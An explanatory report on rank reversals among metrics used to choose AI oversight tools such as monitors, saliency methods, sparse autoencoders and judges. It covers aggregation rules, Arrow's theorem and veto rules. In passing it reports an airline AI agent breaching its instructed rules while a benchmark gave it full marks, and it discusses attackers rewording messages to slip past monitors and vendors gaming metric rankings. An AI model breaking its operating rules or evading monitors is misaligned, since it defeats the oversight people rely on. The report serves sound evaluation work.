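# Rank reversals across metrics when choosing oversight tools

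## What it means for metrics to rank oversight tools in opposite orders

An oversight tool is anything people use to check, score or explain what an AI system does. Developers and auditors usually have several candidates for the same job, and they compare them using metrics, which are numbers meant to show which candidate is better. A rank reversal occurs when one tool beats another on one metric but loses to it on a second. Researchers have documented such reversals among tools that explain image classifiers and among alarms for language models. People disagree about how to choose a tool when this happens.

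### The tools

A saliency method marks which parts of an input most affected a model's output. For an image classifier, the result is a map over the picture, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes as an estimate of how relevant each pixel was to the classification. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that instead analyses the model's internal activity at some layer, which is a long list of numbers. It rewrites that list as a sum of many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one.

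A reward model scores outputs. Developers mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where its scores are the signal that trains a language model towards answers people prefer. They also use it in best-of-N sampling, where the system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, examines both uses.

A judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs in place of human raters. HarmBench, a safety benchmark, relies on a judge to sort responses into harmful and safe, as Zhang (2026) explains in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*

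A monitor scores a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one at the AI developer OpenAI that reviews coding agents' sessions after they end, including their tool use and internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. Other monitors use only the model's internal activity and read no text.

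An eval is a test of an AI system. Anthropic describes it as giving the system an input, then applying grading logic to measure success. Evals, judges and reward models overlap in practice, since an eval often contains a judge and a reward model can serve as a judge.

### The metrics

Most metrics for monitors start from two rates. Suppose human labellers have marked 50 of 200 messages as bad and the other 150 as harmless. Their labels are the reference standard, the answers used to check the monitor. A monitor that flags 40 of the bad messages and 3 of the harmless ones has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Both figures hold for only one threshold. At a lower threshold, the monitor catches more bad messages but also flags more harmless ones.

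AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does away with the threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random bad case and S⁻ that of a random harmless one. An AUROC of .97 therefore means that the monitor gets about 3 pairs in 100 the wrong way round. A wholly uninformative detector gets .5, and the figure stays the same however common or rare bad cases are, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar situations, points out.

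Unlike monitors, SAEs can't be scored against labels, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Researchers instead use proxy metrics, which are easy to compute and stand in for how well the tool would perform in actual use. One that Chanin (2026) audits in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* is sparse probing, which involves training a simple classifier on a handful of the SAE's features and checking how accurately it recognises, for example, the language of a text or a person's profession.

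Rank correlation measures how closely two metrics agree on the order of a set of tools. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order. The two usual forms are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of tools that the two metrics rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the tools' positions in the two rankings.

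Whether a correlation counts as high is partly a matter of judgment. Zhang reworded a judge's instructions in twelve ways and used each version to grade six models on HarmBench. The measured share of harmful responses changed by as much as 24.2 percentage points, yet the rankings of the six models had an average tau of .89. Six models make fifteen pairs, so this is a little under one swapped pair between two versions, on average. Zhang calls such rankings moderately unstable, whereas *Benchmark^2* (2026), which measures how steady a benchmark's rankings stay when the test questions change, counts an average tau above .7 as high. Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the list, which matters most to someone choosing one tool. For that reason, *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) also records how often different evaluation conditions produce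 the same winner.

### Three uses of the term "rank reversal"

The clearest case of two metrics giving conflicting results for the same tools comes from saliency methods, which map how much each pixel matters to a classifier's output. Tomsett and colleagues tested four well-known saliency methods on a classifier of small photographs, with an edge detector, which only traces outlines in the picture, as a baseline. One metric deletes the pixels that the map marks as most important first, so the classifier's confidence should fall fast if the map is right. The other deletes the least important pixels first, in which case confidence should barely change. Both metrics are meant to measure fidelity, or how well the map reflects what the classifier does.

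The two procedures ranked the methods in opposite orders across 10,000 test images. The gradient-times-input method came first on one version of the most-relevant-first test and last on the least-relevant-first test. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later found that other metrics usually produced different rankings from one another, and that no saliency method did well on all of them.

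In decision analysis, "rank reversal" usually refers instead to a change in the order of some candidates when another is added or removed. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) gives an example from the analytic hierarchy process, a method for scoring options on several weighted criteria. Option X scores 1/4 on the first criterion and 3/4 on the second, while option Y scores 3/4 on the first and 1/4 on the second. With equal weights, they tie at 1/2.

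Now there is a third option, Z, which is worse than Y on the first criterion and level with Y on the second. The method rescales the scores on each criterion so that they again add up to one. X, Y and Z now get 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6 on the first criterion and 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 on the second. The totals are 23/60 for X, 21/60 for Y and 16/60 for Z, so X has moved ahead of Y although nobody has changed their mind about either. The rescaling causes this because Z gets a third of the available points on the criterion where Y is strong and only a fifth on the criterion where X is strong.

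Schoner accepts some reversals of this sort. A car buyer who adds a sports saloon to the list may realise that handling matters and reorder the other cars for good reason. The new order will stay the same if the saloon is removed again, and Schoner uses this test to tell a justified reversal from an artefact.

AI benchmarks show the effect too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models on a history test by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. Adding Llama-2 to the comparison moved Claude-3-Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects examined. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) reports that the leading models on another benchmark changed order when weaker ones joined, and connects this with Arrow's theorem, a classic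 result on the limits of voting rules. All of these reversals arise from merging several criteria into one ranking. Merging is one way to resolve disagreement between metrics, and it can cause reversals even when the metrics themselves have not changed.

The term also covers rankings that change with the dataset, the random seed or the evaluation settings while the metric stays the same. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, each from three random seeds. On several metrics every seed produced a different winner, so a researcher who ran the comparison once would have gotten a result that was mostly luck. Seeds mattered much less in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, 2026), which studied anomaly detectors, close relatives of monitors. Their ranking depended more on the choice of datasets and the detectors' own settings than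 on the metric, and far more than on the seed. This is a reason not to blame every unstable ranking on the choice of metric.

When the oversight tool is an eval, changing its settings can also change the ranking of the models under test. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three language models through five alignment benchmarks while varying ordinary settings such as the prompt template and the scoring rule. At least one pair of models swapped places on every benchmark, and all six possible orders occurred on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

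From here on, "rank reversal" means that two metrics rank the same tools in opposite orders. The other two phenomena matter mainly for their relevance to rank reversal, and this report refers to them by description instead of naming them.

### Why two metrics disagree

Noise is probably the first explanation to consider. Chanin ran each SAE benchmark five times on one unchanged SAE, so any spread in the scores came from the benchmark itself. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the features tied to one concept impairs recognition of that concept while leaving others alone. At one of its settings, the average score was .094, and two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by .083 for the gap to be significant at the 95% level. A larger version of sparse probing averaged .80 and required a gap of only .008. If these two metrics rank a pair of similar SAEs in opposite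 orders, the ranking from targeted probe perturbation may be due to chance.

Agreement between metrics also shrank as the candidates became more alike. Among SAEs of deliberately different designs, Chanin's metrics agreed moderately, with an average rho of +.44. Among small variants of a single design, which researchers mostly compare, the average was +.08, close to no agreement. Chanin left out the noisiest metrics before calculating these averages, so noise may not fully explain the drop.

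Two metrics can also disagree because they correctly measure different qualities. AUROC averages over every pair of cases, while the detection rate describes the monitor at one setting. Gao retrained a monitor that predicts whether a language model will refuse a request, this time to improve it at low false-alarm rates. AUROC fell from .934 to .918, but detection at a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms rose from .778 to .811, and actual false alarms fell. Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often.

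The worst case is a metric that measures the wrong thing. The edge detector in the saliency experiment does not use the classifier, so it cannot explain it. Yet it scored best on the test that removes the least important pixels first. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this is because maps that resemble outlines give low relevance to large blocks of flat colour, and painting those blocks over with an average colour removes little that the classifier needs. The classifier stays confident, and the map scores well for a reason unrelated to fidelity. They also noticed that maps with negative relevance values did badly mainly on pictures where the classifier was already almost certain. The reversal they recorded therefore seems to come partly from the test procedure as well as from the methods.

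Repeating the measurement does not expose this kind of error. Tomsett and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychological testing, where a metric is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it should. A valid metric has to be reliable, but a reliable one can be consistently wrong. Chanin makes the same point about SAEs, noting that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the features would pass any check for low noise.

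The three explanations call for different responses. If noise caused the reversal, more data or more seeds will resolve it. If the two metrics capture different qualities, somebody has to decide which quality matters, and more data won't settle that. If one metric is invalid, it should be dropped, however precise it is. But a table of scores can look exactly the same in all three cases.

### An invented example

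A hypothetical company wants to screen the messages people send to its AI assistant and has three monitors to choose from. The numbers below are invented. "Detection kept after rewording" is the share of the bad messages a monitor originally caught that it still catches after an attacker rephrases them. The last column is a rating by staff who reviewed a sample of each monitor's alarms.

| Monitor | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection kept after rewording | Reviewers' rating |
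|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .97 | .40 | .85 | .80 |
| B | .92 | .70 | .60 | .70 |
| C | .90 | .60 | .68 | .65 |

AUROC ranks the tools A, B, C, and detection at 1% false alarms ranks them B, C, A. Both rank B above C, but they order both pairs that involve A differently, so Kendall's tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. The two middle columns order every pair differently, so their tau is −1.

Monitor A's first two scores can both be right. Suppose 5% of harmless messages, perhaps questions from security staff about malware, score above 60% of the bad ones, and every other pair is in the right order. A then gets 5% × 60% = 3% of pairs wrong, which is an AUROC of .97. To keep false alarms down to 1%, the company has to set the threshold high enough to exclude most of those harmless messages, and only the top 40% of bad messages score above it. Monitor B, by contrast, could place 70% of the bad messages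 above all the harmless ones and scatter the rest widely. It would then get many more pairs wrong but still catch at least 70% of the bad messages at the threshold.

Which monitor the company should buy depends on how it uses the four metrics. A has the highest plain average, at .755, against .730 for B and .708 for C. If the company requires at least .50 for detection at 1% false alarms and at least .65 for detection kept after rewording, A fails the first requirement and B fails the second. Only C meets both, though it has the lowest average and ranks first in no column. A company that can flag only 1% of harmless messages, and cares only about detection at that rate, would buy B.

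None of these answers is very robust. Without the reviewers' rating, A and B tie at .74. If the minimum for detection kept after rewording is .70, C fails too and the company has no monitor. If every attacker rephrases and the false-alarm rate doesn't change, multiplying the two middle columns gives the share of bad messages each monitor still catches: 34% for A, 42% for B and 41% for C. B still leads, but only by one percentage point.

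Some people would combine the metrics into a single score or ranking using an aggregation rule, such as the average, so that strength on one metric can offset weakness on another. Others want a veto rule, which excludes any tool that fails a required test whatever its other scores, because they think some failures are too serious to offset. More sceptical people would wait to choose until someone has done a meta-evaluation, which tests the metrics themselves, for instance by scoring a random baseline, a deliberately uninformative tool that a sound metric should put last. Still others think the company should test each monitor on the task it will do, with the traffic and reviewing staff it will actually have, and give that result priority over the general-purpose scores.

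## Combining the metrics into one ranking

Supporters of aggregation rules argue that each metric gives a partial and noisy view of an oversight tool, so relying on several metrics is safer than relying on one. If five metrics each put a pair of monitors in the right order 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of the five will be right about 84% of the time. This gain depends on both the accuracy of the metrics and the independence of their errors. If all five rely on the same mislabelled test cases, they will tend to be wrong together. If each is right only 40% of the time, with independent errors, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time.

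Supporters also want to limit discretion. A company that decides case by case can usually justify the monitor it already prefers, because it can often find a metric on which that monitor does well. Announcing a rule before the scores come in removes much of that freedom and lets outsiders check whether the company followed it.

### Four rules

The simplest rule is the weighted average. Each tool gets the score

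w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where s₁ to sₖ are its scores on k metrics and the weights w₁ to wₖ add up to one. In the invented example of three monitors, equal weights put A first. The rule assumes that a point on one metric is worth a fixed amount on every other. With equal weights, a monitor that gains .05 in AUROC can lose .05 in detection at 1% false alarms and keep its place, even though a useless monitor already scores .5 on the first and only about .01 on the second. Units matter too. If someone entered the detection rates as 40, 70 and 60 instead of .40, .70 and .60, they would swamp the other columns and the order would become B, C, A.

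Rank-based rules avoid this by ignoring the scores and using only each tool's rank on each metric. The average-rank rule averages a tool's ranks across the metrics. A comes first on three metrics and last on one, so its average rank is 1.5, against 2 for B and 2.5 for C. The Borda count awards points for each rank. With m tools, first place on a metric is worth m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place nothing. A gets 6 points, B gets 4 and C gets 2. Without ties, the two rules always produce the same order, because a tool's points on each metric are m minus its rank. The mean win rate, which is the average share of rivals that a tool beats, also produces this order.

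These rules give every one-place gap in rank the same weight, so A's lead of .05 over B on AUROC counts as much as B's lead of .02 over C. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on comparing optimisation algorithms, criticises rank-based comparisons for losing this information.

The Kemeny ranking is the order of the tools with the fewest disagreements, counting one disagreement each time a metric ranks a pair of tools the other way round. For the monitors, the order A, B, C has three disagreements, because detection at 1% false alarms puts both B and C above A, and detection kept after rewording puts C above B. Every other order has at least five. The rule assumes nothing about the size of the gaps between tools, but finding the ranking takes a lot of computation. Ten tools already have 3,628,800 possible orders, and no known method is fast for every large case.

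*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) proposes the Kemeny ranking as the ideal for machine-learning benchmarks and Borda as a fast approximation. Part of the justification is statistical. Suppose every metric's ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking, and a copy becomes less likely the more pairs of systems it reverses. Under a standard model of this kind, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true ranking. But if the metrics measure different qualities, there may be no single true ranking to recover.

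*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) instead offers eight voting rules for different purposes. For example, counting only first places suits someone who wants the best performer on individual metrics, while the threshold rule favours the system that comes last least often.

The choice between averaging and Borda may not matter much for the top place. Colombo and colleagues compared the two on three language benchmarks, and both ranked the same system first each time. The rankings differed further down. On XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the third-best system by average was sixth by Borda. Kendall's tau between the full rankings was .82 to .92. On GLUE, one of the same benchmarks, Rofin and colleagues also found the same winner under both rules, but a tau of only .41. They ranked 30 systems, compared with 105 in the earlier study, so agreement between the rules seems to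 depend a good deal on which systems are included.

The rules differ more when some inputs are badly wrong. Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on a growing number of tasks. Averaging got more than three-quarters of the pairs of systems wrong once 2 to 5 tasks were reversed, depending on how far apart the systems were. A two-stage Borda count, which ranks systems within each task and then across tasks, got that many wrong only once 10 or 11 tasks were reversed. The set-up somewhat disadvantaged averaging, because the reversed scores were more widely spread than the unreversed ones whenever the systems were close together.

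Borda-style rules are also harder to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training to take first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median model needed 22 under mean win rate and 13 under averaging. On MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, the figures were 44.5 and 16. But no reasonable rule is immune, and a short list of metrics offers less protection. Monitor C's vendor could move it to first place under averaging by raising one score, detection at 1% false alarms, from .60 to .80. Under Borda, the vendor would have to get it to first place on at least two metrics where it now loses, such as AUROC and the reviewers' rating.

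### Arrow's theorem

Under a rank-based rule, a tool that nobody would choose can change which of two others wins. Suppose three metrics rank three tools X, Y, Z and two metrics rank them Y, Z, X. Borda gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, so X gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, Y gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and Z gets 2 × 1 = 2. Y wins, and nobody has a reason to choose Z, which is worse than Y on every metric. But without Z, X beats Y 3 to 2. Y won with Z included because Z ranked between Y and X on two metrics, which doubled Y's lead over X on each of them from 1 point to 2.

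The property that Borda lacks is independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of X and Y should depend only on how the metrics order X and Y. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rank-based rule can combine this property with a few others that seem just as modest. With metrics in place of voters, the conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists are:

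- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every metric ranks X above Y, so does the combined ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single metric always determines the combined order, whatever the others show.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The combined order of two tools depends only on how the metrics order those two.

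With three or more tools and at least two metrics, no rule for combining the metrics' rankings into one consistent ranking meets all four conditions. Borda and Kemeny both fail the last condition, although Kemeny happens to rank X first in the example whether or not Z is included.

Pairwise majority voting, which puts one tool above another if more metrics rank it higher, satisfies the last condition but may fail to produce a ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues compared three language models on MMLU's formal logic questions. Two of three metrics put GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two put Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two put GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Searching sets of three metrics, they found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

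Arrow's theorem shows that every rank-based rule breaks some condition on some possible set of rankings, but not how often this happens. Rofin and colleagues measured this by starting with two random GLUE systems, adding the others one at a time, and counting how often a new system changed the existing ranking. The Borda rule averaged about eight changes per run, while the arithmetic mean had none. The Copeland rule, which scores a system by how many rivals it beats in majority votes minus how many beat it, averaged about three.

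The mean produced no rank reversals because it uses the scores themselves, which stay the same when another tool is added. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that start from rankings, so it does not apply to the mean. *Absolute Ranking* recommends using the raw numbers to compare algorithms, since they are available there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen similarly concluded that a satisfactory social decision needs more information than rankings alone.

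However, this works only if the scores are comparable. Zhang and Hardt warn that a task whose scores are unusually spread out can nearly determine the averaged ranking by itself. Even on a shared scale, a point may be much easier to gain on one task than on another. Rescaling each metric so that the best tool gets 1 and the worst gets 0 puts the metrics in the same units, but adding a third tool can then change the order of the other two, as in the analytic hierarchy process.

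### Diverse metrics make unstable rankings

Even apart from Arrow's theorem, combining inputs that disagree has a drawback. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, all of which combine tasks rather than metrics. They defined a benchmark's diversity as 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the tasks' rankings are as varied as random ones. They defined sensitivity as how far the final ranking can move after a change that should not matter. For win rates, that change was adding weaker models, and for averages, it was replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks every gap between models on that task by the same proportion and so keeps their order.

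More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, meaning that a larger share of model pairs changed order. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was .96 when models were ranked by average score and .61 when they were ranked by win rate. SuperGLUE, whose tasks are fairly alike, had a diversity of .13, and the most disruptive change Zhang and Hardt found reversed 12% of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of .82, and the most disruptive change they found there reversed 54%.

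These figures come from a deliberate search for the most disruptive change, so they overstate what would happen in ordinary use. For averages, shrinking the gaps on a task has the same effect as giving it less weight, and the search allowed some tasks to carry a hundred times the weight of others. Even when no task could lose more than half its weight, Zhang and Hardt could still move a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard by 45% of the length of the table.

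This is a problem for anyone who wants to use aggregation to settle a rank reversal. Combining metrics that always agree adds little to using any one of them, while combining metrics that rank the tools in opposite orders adds more but produces a less stable ranking.

### Single-peaked rankings

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko et al., February 2026) replies that real metrics do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Arrow's first condition is therefore stricter than a benchmark needs, and dropping it makes the other conditions compatible in some cases.

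Their main example is single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the tools can be arranged along one axis so that each metric has a best point, its peak, and tools rank steadily lower in each direction away from it. Size is a natural axis for language models. Speed might peak at the small end, and accuracy at an intermediate or large size.

On MMLU's questions about human ageing, for example, accuracy ranks the newer version of GPT-4 first, the older version second and GPT-3.5 third. Speed reverses this order. Output length ranks the older GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and the newer GPT-4 third. All three rankings have a single peak if the older GPT-4 is in the middle of the axis. Each metric has a different winner, but the older GPT-4 beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

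Cycles cannot occur here. If the peaks of an odd number of metrics are marked along the axis, the tool at the middle peak beats any tool to its right, because more than half of the metrics peak at or to the left of the middle, and all of these rank tools lower the further right they are beyond that point. By the same reasoning, it beats any tool to its left. The remaining rankings are still single-peaked after the winner is removed, so the argument can be repeated until every tool has a place. Each comparison involves only two tools, so a third cannot affect it.

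Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, which makes 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of these settings (41%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 MMLU subjects. Many of those settings used metrics that hardly differed. When all the metrics were versions of accuracy, which differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they tolerate, the condition held in 411 of 415 settings. When speed or output length was included, it held in 1,015 of 3,071 (33%), so a buyer is more likely to face a rank reversal in those settings.

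Single-peaked rankings were also more common because many model sets were small. With three models and three metrics, even random rankings are single-peaked 78% of the time, compared with 93% for the real rankings on individual subjects. With nine models, the real rankings were single-peaked 23% of the time, still far above the .004% expected by chance. The researchers also compared seven classifiers by accuracy and two running times on 80 datasets from OpenML, and the rankings were not single-peaked on any dataset.

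However, majority voting can work without this condition. It gave a complete ranking without cycles on 40 of the OpenML datasets, and one classifier beat every other on 61. Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend checking first for a full majority ranking, then for a single winner. If neither exists, they recommend finding the smallest group of classifiers whose members all beat every classifier outside it, then choosing from that group based on what the application needs.

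The rankings of the three monitors are not single-peaked, because each monitor comes last on at least one metric and so none can sit in the middle of the axis. Majority voting still ranks them A, B, C, since A beats both B and C by three metrics to one, and B beats C by the same margin.

### Which metrics get a vote

All these rules start from a list of metrics, so whoever draws up the list can decide the result. Suppose the company adds detection at 0.5% and at 2% false alarms to its table, and both rank the monitors B, C, A, just as detection at 1% does. Under Borda, B now has 8 points, A 6 and C 4. B replaces A as the winner, even though the company has learned very little from the added metrics. This risk is particularly relevant when researchers can choose from many overlapping metrics, as with saliency methods in the LATEC benchmark.

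Rofin and colleagues ranked seven language models on performance, efficiency and fairness. They had four efficiency measures for every task, including running time and power use, so a plain Borda count favoured small, fast models. When they weighted the three groups 40%, 30% and 30%, DistilBERT won. When they first ranked the models within each group and then combined the three rankings with the same weights, ALBERT won. DeBERTa, which had the best average performance, did not win under either weighted method.

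Grouping similar metrics is probably the best available defence against double counting, but it requires judging which metrics measure the same thing. Correlation is an imperfect guide, since two metrics may agree because they are redundant or because they are independent and both right. In the second case, the combined ranking should count their agreement as evidence.

Weights raise a similar difficulty. In the monitor example, detection at 1% false alarms has 25% of the weight in the plain average. If its weight rises above 31%, with the rest split equally among the other three metrics, B overtakes A. It would be hard to argue that 25% is reasonable and 31% is not. On SuperGLUE, Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of 22 systems could beat every rival in a majority comparison under some choice of weights. One of them, T5, did so when two metrics shared all the weight. Publishing a formula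 therefore does little to prevent favouritism if its author chose the weights after seeing the scores.

Large collections of metrics also cost a lot to run, so benchmark designers often publish a smaller version. BIG-bench, for instance, cut more than 200 metrics to 24. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) defines two ways a subset can represent the full collection.

The first definition, positional representation, ensures that a tool that ranks high on many metrics still ranks high on some in the subset. With 100 metrics and a group size of 10, a tool that comes first on 23 metrics must come first on at least two in the subset. The same rule applies to placing in the top two, the top three and so on. Positional proportionality also prevents the subset from overrepresenting a tool's high rankings. For every tool and cutoff, the share of metrics that rank the tool at or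 above the cutoff must be the same in the subset as in the full collection, within an error ε.

A subset that satisfies positional proportionality gives approximately the same Borda result as the full collection. In the worst case, the number of metrics it needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. The number does not depend on the size of the full collection. A long list can therefore be shortened without changing the outcome much, but if the full list is lopsided, a representative subset will be too. Procaccia and colleagues let the user name groups of metrics that must be represented, but choosing the groups again requires judgement.

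On the original four metrics, the equal-weight average, average rank, Borda and Kemeny all choose monitor A, even though it misses 60% of the bad messages at the 1% false-alarm rate. Rofin and colleagues question whether strength on one criterion should always make up for weakness on another, and count this compensation among the drawbacks of adding up scores. Borda has a form of the same drawback, because A's three first places outweigh its last place however low its detection rate falls. People who favour a veto rule would reject A for its detection rate alone, and some of them cite a formal proof that averages can hide a critical failure.

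## Letting a failed test rule a tool out

Supporters of veto rules think that some properties of an oversight tool are necessary, so strength elsewhere cannot make up for their absence. A saliency map that would look the same for any classifier can't explain a particular one, however clear it is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives an example from software that reads invoices and bank statements. Developers usually compare such software by the share of characters it gets wrong. On that metric, a wrong letter in a sentence counts about as much as an error that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. If a company pays the inflated amount, the software's accuracy on the other characters doesn't reduce the loss.

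### What a weighted average can hide

Unless a critical metric gets all the weight, a weighted average can rank a tool that scores 0 on it above a tool that doesn't. Suppose every metric runs from 0 to 1 and the critical one has weight w, which is less than 1. Tool F scores 0 on the critical metric and 1 on all the others, so its weighted average is 1 − w. Tool G scores c on every metric, so its average is c. F beats G whenever c is below 1 − w, and because 1 − w is above zero, some positive c always meets that condition. With a weight of .2, F averages .80 and beats a tool that scores .70 on every metric, including the critical one.

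A weight of .4 would put this pair in the right order, since F would fall to .60. But F would still beat a tool that scores .55 on every metric. Only a weight of 1 removes the problem, and then the other metrics have no effect. Under equal weights, adding metrics makes the problem worse, since F gets .50 with two metrics and .90 with ten.

The proof shows that a tool with a critical failure can win on average score, but not how often this will happen. Few real tools are perfect on everything except one metric. Someone who likes averages could also score a critical failure as −10 instead of 0. F would then lose under any reasonable weight, so the penalty would effectively be a veto.

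### Forms of veto

The simplest veto rule sets a minimum for each required metric. In the invented example of three monitors, only monitor C meets minimums of .50 for detection at a 1% false alarm rate and .65 for detection kept after rewording.

Lonkar adds two conditions. The company should fix its limits before it sees any test results, and it should allow for sampling error by applying the error limit to the upper end of a confidence interval for the tool's error rate. Sampling error matters even for a tool that makes no errors in testing. If software reads 100 invoice totals without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. It would have to read 299 totals without a mistake to show that the rate is below 1%.

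With fixed minimums, whether C passes depends only on C's own scores, so adding a fourth monitor cannot change the result. Arrow's theorem does not apply, because the rule uses actual scores and only sorts tools into those that pass and those that fail. If a company then uses a Borda count to rank the tools that passed, their order can again depend on which other tools are being ranked, although the failed tools cannot affect it. A minimum set relative to the other tools, such as 90% of the best score, also makes the result depend on which tools are present.

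ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that Bernard Roy and his colleagues began developing in the 1960s, uses a relative veto. *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* explains that these methods compare options using two tests, concordance and non-discordance. In a simple version, one tool outranks another if it does at least as well on metrics that carry enough of the total weight (concordance) and does not lose by more than a set amount, the veto threshold, on any metric (non-discordance).

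Suppose the four metrics have equal weight, a tool needs 70% of the weight to outrank another, and the veto threshold is .25 on every metric. A does better than B on three metrics, or 75% of the weight, but B leads by .30 in detection at 1% false alarms, so the veto stops A from outranking B. B cannot outrank A either, because it wins on only one metric. Both outrank C, so the method keeps A and B and eliminates C, the only monitor that met the fixed minimums. A's weakness in detection counts against it only in comparison with B. C leads A by just .20 on that metric, which is below the veto threshold, so if B's vendor withdrew, A would be the sole choice.

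Softer rules lower the score of an uneven tool without excluding it. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the generalised mean

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₖᵖ)/k)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₖ are scores on k dimensions and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score.

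Fourati applied these means to ten ability scores for the language model GPT-5. The ordinary average was 58% and the geometric mean 16%. The geometric mean would have been zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, but Fourati set a tiny minimum for every score. A minimum a thousand times higher would roughly double the 16%. Fourati also rejects the lowest score as a practical measure, because it stays the same until the weakest ability improves. As a compromise, Fourati proposes averaging Mₚ over all p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%.

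Another option is to cap the average at the worst critical score. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that does this when checking AI agents' work against the rules in their instructions. In one test, an airline's AI agent cancelled a customer's two duplicate bookings. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because the database ended up correct. AgentPex found several rule breaches, including a failure to check that the cancellations had gone through, and gave it 85 out of 100, the agent's lowest critical score.

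These rules lead to different purchases in the monitor example. The capped average below treats only detection at 1% false alarms as critical.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | .755 | .730 | .708 | A |
| Geometric mean | .717 | .721 | .699 | B |
| Capped average | .40 | .70 | .60 | B |
| Lowest score | .40 | .60 | .60 | B or C |
| Fixed minimums | fails | fails | passes | C |
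| ELECTRE-style veto | remains | remains | outranked | A or B |

The lowest-score rule also has the weakness of treating .60 as equally bad on every metric. An AUROC of .60 is close to useless, while a detection rate of .60 at a 1% false alarm rate may be quite good. Fixed minimums avoid this problem because each metric has its own limit.

### The saliency sanity checks

The best-known example in this field of ruling out a tool because it failed a test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Researchers had often chosen saliency methods because the maps looked convincing. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all. They argued that a user can safely reject a method that ignores something the task requires it to reflect.

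The first test compares the map for a trained network with the map for the same image after random values have replaced some or all of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A network with random weights can no longer recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network recognised one should change a great deal. The main version of the test starts at the output layer and randomises each layer in turn towards the input, until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps. The researchers also randomised single layers while the others kept their learned weights, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing.

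In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't be showing how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

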